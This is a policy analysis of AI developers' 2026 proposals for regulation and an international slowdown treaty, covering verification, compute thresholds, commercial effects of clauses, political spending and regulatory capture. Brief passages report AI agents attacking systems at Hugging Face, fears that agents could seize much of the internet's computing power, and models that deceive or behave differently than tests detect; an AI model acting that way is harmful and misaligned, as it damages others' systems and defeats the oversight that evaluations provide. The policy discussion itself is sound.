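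Amodei also gives a good reason to keep detailed requirements out of a treaty's main text. In his experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, a company following a fixed list can put 95% of its compliance effort into requirements that hardly matter, and still miss some of the biggest risks. A company can change its policy fairly easily, but a law is harder to change, and a treaty is harder still.

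For the rest of the world, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, help defend one another, and admit countries that met the coalition's standards. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would be closer to an alliance than to a treaty with inspectors. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but wants tighter export controls on China in the meantime.

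### A conditional offer to pause

That same month, Anthropic made an offer more directly relevant to a treaty. *When AI builds itself* was written by Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They report that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. If the trend continues, AI might design its own successors without human help, which they call full recursive self-improvement.

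Clark and Favaro think the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development while safety research catches up. They expect Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. An agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

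Clark and Favaro acknowledge that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. They note that the verification systems behind nuclear treaties took decades to build, and they don't think there is that much time. One company could pause immediately, but they argue that this would mostly change which company was in front.

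Anthropic has stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and these conditions mean the offer commits it to fairly little, because it doesn't have to stop if one capable developer refuses to. But any government would want much the same conditions before it restrained its own companies. The offer would be more useful to a drafter if Anthropic listed the logs, sites and staff it would open to inspectors during a pause.

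OpenAI put more emphasis on who should decide. It argued in a June 3 report, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group." It wanted democratic governments to have the final say on rules and safeguards. This principle is sound for American law, but it doesn't explain how decisions would be made under an agreement with China.

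### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a different kind of regulator, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. A contributor to Lawfare had already suggested a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted the structure in its framework in June.

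Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would give the body a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

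The industry would probably supply most of the money, because good staff and large-scale testing are expensive. If five developers split a budget of $80 million equally, roughly the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, each would pay $16 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. The greater risk is that a company could threaten to withhold its share after a bad result. A compulsory fee set by law would prevent that.

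Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This avoids the problems of counting compute, but like any capability test, it can't be used to decide whether a training run may begin, because the model has to be trained first. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, but some developers might prefer to score just below the threshold once the tests became compulsory.

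A 30-day review would also do little to slow development. If Anthropic's trend continued, the length of tasks that leading models can handle would grow by about 19% in that time. The developer could keep training its next model and use the one under review for its own research. Anthropic's June proposal has a similar gap. It lets the government block a model's release, but not a company's use of its best model in-house to build a better one, which is the case that worries Clark and Favaro.

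Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year and claimed that the heads of the other main developers agreed "at a high level," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But they disagreed about the government's powers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which compared the views of Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, noted that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary participation. All three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

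Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, also described growing support for the idea. Bessent may bring the same model to the AI dialogue with China. Other countries might copy an American body's tests without a treaty, but China would probably object to sending its companies' unreleased models to an organization that works with America's national laboratories.

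### The September essay

Employees of AI companies pressed for an international slowdown before most of their employers did. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

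On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. His posts started a public argument, which Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Amodei published his essay four days later.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why Amodei changed his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

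Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to stop training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

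His plan has three steps, which governments and companies needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic has begun to do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

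The embedded evaluators would partly fill the gap in Anthropic's June proposal by examining how a company trains its models as well as the finished products.

### What each rung would reveal

Amodei describes a series of steps for agreements with rival states, starting with bans on narrow dangerous uses, then shared testing before release, and finally a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Developers would probably have to disclose more at each step.

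Of the possible agreements, a ban on a dangerous use would require the least from developers. If governments agreed not to let anyone use AI to design biological weapons, for example, a developer might have to describe its safeguards and report attempts to get around them, with customers' names removed. Those reports would help against terrorists and criminals, but much less against a government that ran its own weapons program on its own copy of a model. This kind of ban may therefore be one of the hardest agreements to verify, though it may also be the easiest to sign.

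In a mild form of shared testing, each government would test its own companies' models and exchange methods and scores with the other, which is close to what Bessent expected from the dialogue with China. Developers would have to disclose test results, a description of their safeguards and the approximate planned release date of each model. In a more demanding form, the other country's experts would test the model. They could work at the developer's site without receiving the weights, but they would learn what the model was good at, and the developer might learn from their most sensitive questions which weapons or weaknesses worried their government.

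Drafters of a speed limit on AI development would first have to define speed. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things over different periods. If a treaty allowed companies to go up to three times their old speed, Anthropic could be in breach on the first two measures and well within the limit on METR's.

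METR's measure is the most relevant of these because it tracks the models' progress rather than the staff's output. To use it, inspectors would need test scores for unreleased models, as well as records of how much computing went into research and how much more efficient training had become. Without those records, a company could speed up and attribute the faster progress to extra chips. Anthropic withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's public report, but under a treaty, inspectors answering partly to rival governments might have to examine them. A neutral reviewer who reported only whether a company was above the limit would reduce the exposure, but someone outside the company would still have to see the evidence.

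### Support, objections and China

Some of Anthropic's rivals responded warmly. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right," and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. These responses are encouraging, but neither man had agreed to a particular limit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

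The companies are more divided over detailed texts than over general calls for caution. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI signed only one chapter. An international agreement that lists specific duties would probably divide them in similar ways.

China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's slowdown plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centers abroad. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China," which Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, treated as disqualifying for a would-be diplomat. Shultz added that Altman was reportedly due at the state dinner for Xi Jinping that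 month.

The chip controls make sense if the American lead gives developers room to slow down. But Amodei's own argument is also a reason for China to resist. In his June essay, he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese leader who believed that could hardly sign an agreement that kept China behind.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept permanent second place, and would threaten tighter trade restrictions to bring about a mutual deal. This differs from Amodei's approach because a threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing would spare it the restrictions, whereas Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls while it negotiates.

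President Trump, who publicly opposed global regulation of AI in November, is another obstacle. For now, Washington is more likely to agree to the domestic testing the companies have requested than to a binding limit, shared with China, on the pace of AI development.

### The November follow-up

On November 30, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also described steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken toward following them. He wrote that the White House had by then issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry.

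The speed limit had thus moved from the top tier of an international scheme to a proposal for domestic law. A domestic limit could help a treaty by giving American officials experience in measuring speed before they negotiate over it. It could also restrict American companies but not their Chinese rivals, which would give the American companies a strong reason to lobby for a loose limit.

Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable." In June, the Institute, his company's research arm, had said that having the option to pause would be good for the world. The two views can be consistent if he was rejecting an open-ended halt and the Institute was describing a short, verified one. A negotiator would still need to know which view is Anthropic's official position.

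Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" relies too little on other countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. The main question is how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. A domestic slowdown might work if a year or two is enough, but an agreement with China becomes close to essential if it takes a decade. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it.

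### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who leads | Can government block a release? | China's place | Who pays | What outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June to November | US government, then a coalition of democracies | Yes, from the start | Under chip controls, but a partner in safety talks | Developers hire their own evaluators under the June framework | Models, training processes and the speed of progress |
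| Anthropic Institute, June | Developers in several countries, with governments' help | Not part of the offer | Its leading developers would have to take part | Left open | Whether other developers have really slowed or stopped |
| Hassabis, July | A US standards body under federal oversight | Not at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market | Its frontier models could face the same tests | Mostly industry | Models before release |
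| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | US government, supporting an international effort | Not addressed | Not named | Left open | To be worked out |

The June framework, Hassabis's standards body and the five principles of November are all domestic proposals, although Hassabis hopes his proposal will lead to shared international standards. The coalition of democracies is international but leaves China out, at least at first. Only the Institute's conditional offer, the employees' request and the last step of Amodei's September plan deal with the kind of agreement rivals would have to verify, and none of the three is a draft text.

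A government could test how serious the companies are with fairly little effort by asking each developer to state in writing what evidence should start a slowdown, what should end it, which measure of speed it would accept, and which records it would show to foreign inspectors. The companies should answer separately, so that a cautious one can't hold back the rest. Answers that named particular logs and test results would give negotiators something to work with, and a refusal would also help show how serious a company is.

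## Who gains and who loses from each clause

A company's answers would probably depend on how each clause would affect its business. The table gives judgments of the likely commercial effects on five kinds of company if the United States and China both joined a treaty. The Chinese laboratory in the table releases its model weights and has fewer chips than its American rivals, which isn't true of every Chinese developer.

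| Clause | Closed-model leader | Close follower | Open-weight developer | Chinese laboratory | Cloud or chip company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold for reporting | Still has to report | May escape | Mostly escapes | Often escapes, having fewer chips | Has fewer customers to check |
| Training cap that rises each year | Can keep building | Can keep pace if it has the money | Needs ever more computing | Falls behind if it can't get chips | Keeps selling for larger runs |
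| Existing models stay in use | Keeps its revenue and its lead | Keeps its revenue | Copies stay legal | Keeps its foreign users | Keeps the work of serving them |
| Exemption for research | Gains if large experiments qualify | Gains a way to catch up | Gains new methods | Can offset its chip shortage with better methods | Sells computing for research |
| Exemption for internal use | Gains most, since its best model may be unreleased | Gains less | Gains little, since its models are public | Fears a hidden American lead | Gains some sales |
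| Exemption for serving users | Protects its main income | Same | Helps firms that host its models | Helps, if it has chips to spare | Gains most |
| Exemption for national security | Gains if it has defense contracts | Same | Gains little | Gains at home, loses trust abroad | Gains government orders |
| License to release weights | Faces fewer free rivals | Same, unless it releases weights itself | Loses its main way to win users | Loses foreign users | Hosts fewer open models |
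| Limit on the rate of progress | Slows down, but is harder to overtake | Depends on the wording | Gets time to catch up | Gains time, or gets stuck in second place | Sells fewer new chips |
| Broad confidentiality | Gains most, having most to hide | Learns less about the leader | Gains for methods, not weights | Can hide state links but can't check rivals | Protects customer records |

### How the wording changes the winner

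The level of a compute threshold can decide which companies have any duties at all. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's public estimates, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Raising Europe's threshold from 10^25 to California's 10^26 would therefore have exempted about fifteen models from the rules that automatically impose duties on their developers. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers don't publish their compute.

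California also reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares start-ups, but a treaty shouldn't copy it. A state laboratory may have no revenue, so a government could avoid the heavier duties by moving its largest training run there.

An exemption for serving users would protect the income of nearly every company in the table. The drafter could limit the exemption to outputs that nobody later uses for training, so that companies can't use it to hide reinforcement learning.

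National security exemptions are more dangerous to a treaty, because each government could move its most advanced project into a military program. A narrower clause could let governments keep a training run's purpose secret but still count its compute toward the cap. Security powers can also hurt a leading developer. On June 12, 2026, the US government blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. A foreign customer that lost access would have had a good reason to try an open-weight model it could run itself.

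The wording of a speed limit matters just as much. Suppose a leader scores 100 on an agreed measure of capability and a follower scores 60. If the treaty lets each company double its score every year, they can reach 400 and 240 after two years, which leaves the follower at 60% of the leader's level. If the treaty instead sets a common ceiling of 200 in the first year and 400 in the second, the follower may catch up. A follower should want a common ceiling, while a leader should prefer a limit on each company's growth rate.

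### A freeze at the current frontier

Suppose the leader's best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the follower's took 2 × 10^26. A treaty bans any new training run above 5 × 10^26 FLOP but lets existing models stay in use. Nobody can overtake the leader with a larger training run, but the follower can still match the size of the leader's run and might do better with a more efficient method.

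The financial effect on the leader depends on whether the follower catches up. In this invented example, the leader earns $20 billion a year from its model before training costs, and spends $12 billion a year on training. Without a freeze, a better model would raise its earnings to $40 billion in the second year. With a freeze, it stops training. If the follower catches up after a year, competition halves the leader's earnings to $10 billion. The two-year totals are:

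No freeze: 20 + 40 − 24 = $36 billion

Freeze, and the follower catches up: 20 + 10 = $30 billion

Freeze, and the follower can't catch up: 20 + 20 = $40 billion

The leader does best in the third case, unless it has already committed more than $4 billion of its $24 billion in training spending. It would then have earned more without the freeze, though it might recover some of the committed money by using the chips to serve customers.

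Investors might object even if the leader earned more over two years. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). At that value, the company in the example would be worth fifty times its annual earnings of $20 billion. Few investors would pay that much for a company that had to stop improving its main product.

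The third case is most likely if the cap is below the level of models already in use. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have this effect, since its cap of 10^24 FLOP wouldn't apply to existing models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company that already had a much larger model could keep selling it, but no newcomer could lawfully train one on the same scale. The strictest cap could therefore give an incumbent the most protection from new rivals. The danger could still justify a low cap, but governments might then need to regulate the incumbent's prices or require it to serve competitors.

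Open-weight models would weaken that protection. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The leader normally stays ahead by releasing a better model every few months. Under a freeze it couldn't do that, and customers could compare its paid model with a free one that was nearly as good, so it would probably have to cut its price.

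Negotiators need to choose the starting date as carefully as the number. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and the treaty takes a year to enter into force, the largest run could grow from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and companies would have a strong incentive to finish models before then. Negotiators could define "existing model" by a date before the talks became public, but they would then have to decide what to do with models finished after that date.

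American and Chinese companies would also want different caps. A trailing Chinese laboratory could accept a cap at the level of the best American models if it had the chips to catch up. A cap below its own best model would lock in its market position, which the Chinese government would find much harder to accept.

### What developers asked for in real laws

The best record of developers' positions on particular clauses concerns California's SB 1047. The bill would have required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down training, according to the California Assembly analysis.

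In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told legislators it would support the bill if they amended it. The legislators adopted many of its proposed amendments. The revised bill dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, whose guidance Anthropic had considered too rigid, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. On August 21, in a letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

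Anthropic thus gave qualified support to a bill that would bind it. In its letter, Anthropic wrote that the bill would affect large developers like itself "while largely exempting smaller players." It still objected to parts of the bill, including the customer checks for cloud providers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, on the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security and decide how to balance open and closed models. It supported federal bills instead, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. In 2024, preferring federal law meant opposing the bill closest to passing, though it didn't necessarily mean preferring weak law, since Congress could in principle write stricter rules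 than California.

Google said the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, LAist reported. Meta, then a leading open-weight developer, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

Meta had a particular problem because a developer can't control what others do with weights they have downloaded. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that critics expected liability to discourage open-weight releases, which would hurt start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own models. The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open development, warned of more reliance on proprietary systems. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the bill "might protect the Big Tech", according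 to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Her institute receives money from Google and IBM, which makes it somewhat harder to argue that she was protecting their smaller rivals.

SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which made it easier for small companies to accept. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, one of his reasons was that this limit could miss smaller dangerous models.

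Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later with much lighter duties. It turned developers' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field", according to a California Senate press release. That favored companies that already published safety plans, because their extra costs were small and their rivals had to start publishing them too. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

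New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Hochul signed it that December, and amendments followed in March 2026. An early version required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither. CSIS attributes the loss of the evaluation requirement to fierce opposition. Illinois has since approved a law that keeps an evaluation requirement, so industry resistance doesn't always succeed.

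Anthropic says it supported new transparency laws in several states. In July 2026, it repeated its June call for binding rules, backed by civil penalties, on its own models and those of its rivals (Anthropic, 2026). In the same announcement, it asked for tighter chip export controls and action against distillation, which would mainly hurt its competitors.

In Europe, the industry submission failed to raise the threshold for systemic risk. Developers may have had more success with the code of practice. They said that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, and the final code allows exceptions to that requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then accepted the code, although it bound them.

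### The political money on both sides

A company that dislikes a treaty clause can also fight it in Congress. If a president submits an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block it. Two political networks with money from people or companies in AI tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections.

The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the group had raised more than $100 million by late June.

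Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave that arm $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that it not use the money to influence elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but it can let the group spend more of other donors' money on them. Amodei also personally gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

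Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups favoring lighter rules $22 million, so the industry's money went to both sides. Both sides spent heavily on the race of Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Sledge found that his race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries, or 42%. Stan puts the total for the race slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him.

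Bores lost in June despite having more money behind him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a clear victory for lighter regulation. In November, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina lost after Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting him, the most it spent on any candidate in a competitive general election. AI political groups had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by then, and most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

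These groups and others like them raised more than they spent on the campaign. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals before the election. Some of that money remains available for future political spending. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

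Chinese laboratories make the strongest open-weight models, so a clause about releasing weights would fall heavily on them. Raschka estimates that the Chinese model Kimi is about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six. Both estimates leave out closed models that companies haven't released.

In a joint report on November 20, the Republican chairmen of two House committees examined American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 customer exchanges a day (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. The report says companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy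 to customize and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

The report's strongest security argument concerns hacking. In September, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. The report concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking, though its own example still shows a five-month gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a slightly longer gap in October. Either gap is short if defenders need more than half a year to fix their software.

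But an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal. The report recommends building American open-weight models as an alternative, so its objection can't be to open weights alone. To limit this danger, a treaty would need to require pre-release tests of a model's abilities, wherever its developer is based.

The report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. This is a reason to distrust a particular developer, and it justifies more caution in a power station than in a food delivery app. The committees accept that running a model on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending customer data to China.

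Federal investigators found that Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and used those answers to train their own. This copying may help a rival government catch up. It also lets a competitor avoid some of the cost of research, so American developers would benefit from a ban on copying even if it did nothing for security.

*Price and dependence.* The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the inquiry also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. That is mainly a commercial concern, although dependence could become a security problem if Beijing cut off updates. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Some newer Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate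 separate terms.

The report's recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Those limits match the security concerns fairly well. A general ban would also protect American developers from cheaper competitors and raise costs for their customers. Global Times had made the point about costs in August in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), but it is a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the dispute.

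American developers have also proposed leaving China out of the rule-making. At a private lunch during the G7 summit in June, Amodei told heads of government that cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips should exclude China, according to an anonymous source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Keeping advanced chips from a rival's military is a security aim, but excluding China would also handicap the Chinese laboratories that undercut Anthropic's prices, and chipmakers would lose sales.

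Beijing may have its own reasons to accept limits on releasing model weights. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The American and Chinese governments could each agree to require a license for releasing the weights of any model that tests above a set level of hacking ability, with the same test for companies in both countries. Exclusions that name Chinese companies would have to stay in American procurement and trade law, since China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that contained them.

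## Do the companies' calls for regulation amount to regulatory capture?

Several developers that warn about the dangers of AI have also proposed rules that would burden their competitors. Critics call this regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation for capture, which is that an industry has more money than the public and cares more about any particular rule, because the public's interest is spread over millions of people. According to the paper, AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, officials know less than the companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

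Capture needn't involve corruption, but it does require the government to act, so a company's proposal is at most an attempt at capture. Industry support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is captured, because it may be a good rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter asks for three things before calling a rule captured: an account of what the public interest required, evidence that the industry tried to change the rule, and evidence that the rule moved away from the public interest as a result.

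### Four theories and the evidence they need

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Control over who may enter the market is one of the main things they seek. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. A critic applying this to AI would need to show that developers sought a rule and that it kept newcomers out. A chief executive's speech in favor of licensing would be weak evidence of this, while strong evidence would be a license that no new company ever managed to get.

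Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. To make this case against an AI developer, a critic would need cost figures for the developer and its rivals, and some reason to expect customers to move to the developer that wanted the rule.

Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains how moral and commercial interests can support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in 2023, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and some AI executives as the bootleggers. To show regulatory capture, a critic has to find a clause that helps the companies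 and that the campaigners' aims didn't require. It isn't enough to show that both groups fear AI, or say they do.

Companies can also capture regulators through the information they supply. Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how companies can submit so much technical material that officials and public-interest groups can't keep up. More simply, officials may have only the industry's figures. Evidence of this kind of capture would be a decision based on claims that officials couldn't check and that later proved wrong in the industry's favor. One possible case is the exclusion of abandoned experiments from counts of training compute, which favors developers, but nobody has shown that the exclusion is wrong.

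### What compliance costs do to small companies

Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year for staff, tests and audits. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. If the rule exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the smaller company would avoid this cost.

| Annual revenue | Burden without the exemption | Burden with the exemption |
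|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | None |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The smallest company has an advantage over all the others, and companies just above the revenue threshold bear the heaviest burden. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would spend the entire increase on compliance. Drafters could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

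Anthropic's June framework has such an exemption. It would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with no revenue, but $20 million would be at most 2% of its research budget. The framework's compliance costs would therefore do little to keep small companies out.

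Suppose the rule has no exemption and drives the $200 million company out of business, and a fifth of its revenue, $40 million, moves to the leader. If the leader keeps 60% of that as profit, it gains $24 million and pays $20 million to comply. Salop and Scheffman's mechanism works here, but a $4 million net gain is hardly worth a lobbying campaign to a company with $50 billion in revenue. The rule would also do little harm to large rivals. To take 10% of a $5 billion rival's revenue, it would have to cost $500 million, which is 1% of the leader's revenue.

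Control over releases could matter far more than paperwork. If a new model would add 10% to the leader's $50 billion in annual revenue, each month's delay would cost it about $417 million. A regulator that delayed every company equally would therefore hurt the leader, but one that delayed its competitors more often would protect it. Critics should focus more on who chooses the tests, who runs them and who can appeal.

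### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made regulatory capture central to his criticism of the leading companies, which he called "a cartel by any other name." He published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Gomez agrees that AI's risks are real and that it needs guardrails, but he objects to a few dominant American companies writing the safety standards for everyone while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

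Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable credit ratings for its rules on financial firms. It recognized three rating agencies but never published criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Companies paid the agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

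The rating agencies are a good warning about AI evaluators. Anthropic's June framework would have developers hire their own evaluators, and a small approved group could become comfortable and lenient. But the government's barrier protected the agencies, not the banks whose securities they rated, from competition. The car example fits the charge against developers better, because the manufacturers used a real safety concern to gain control over other businesses.

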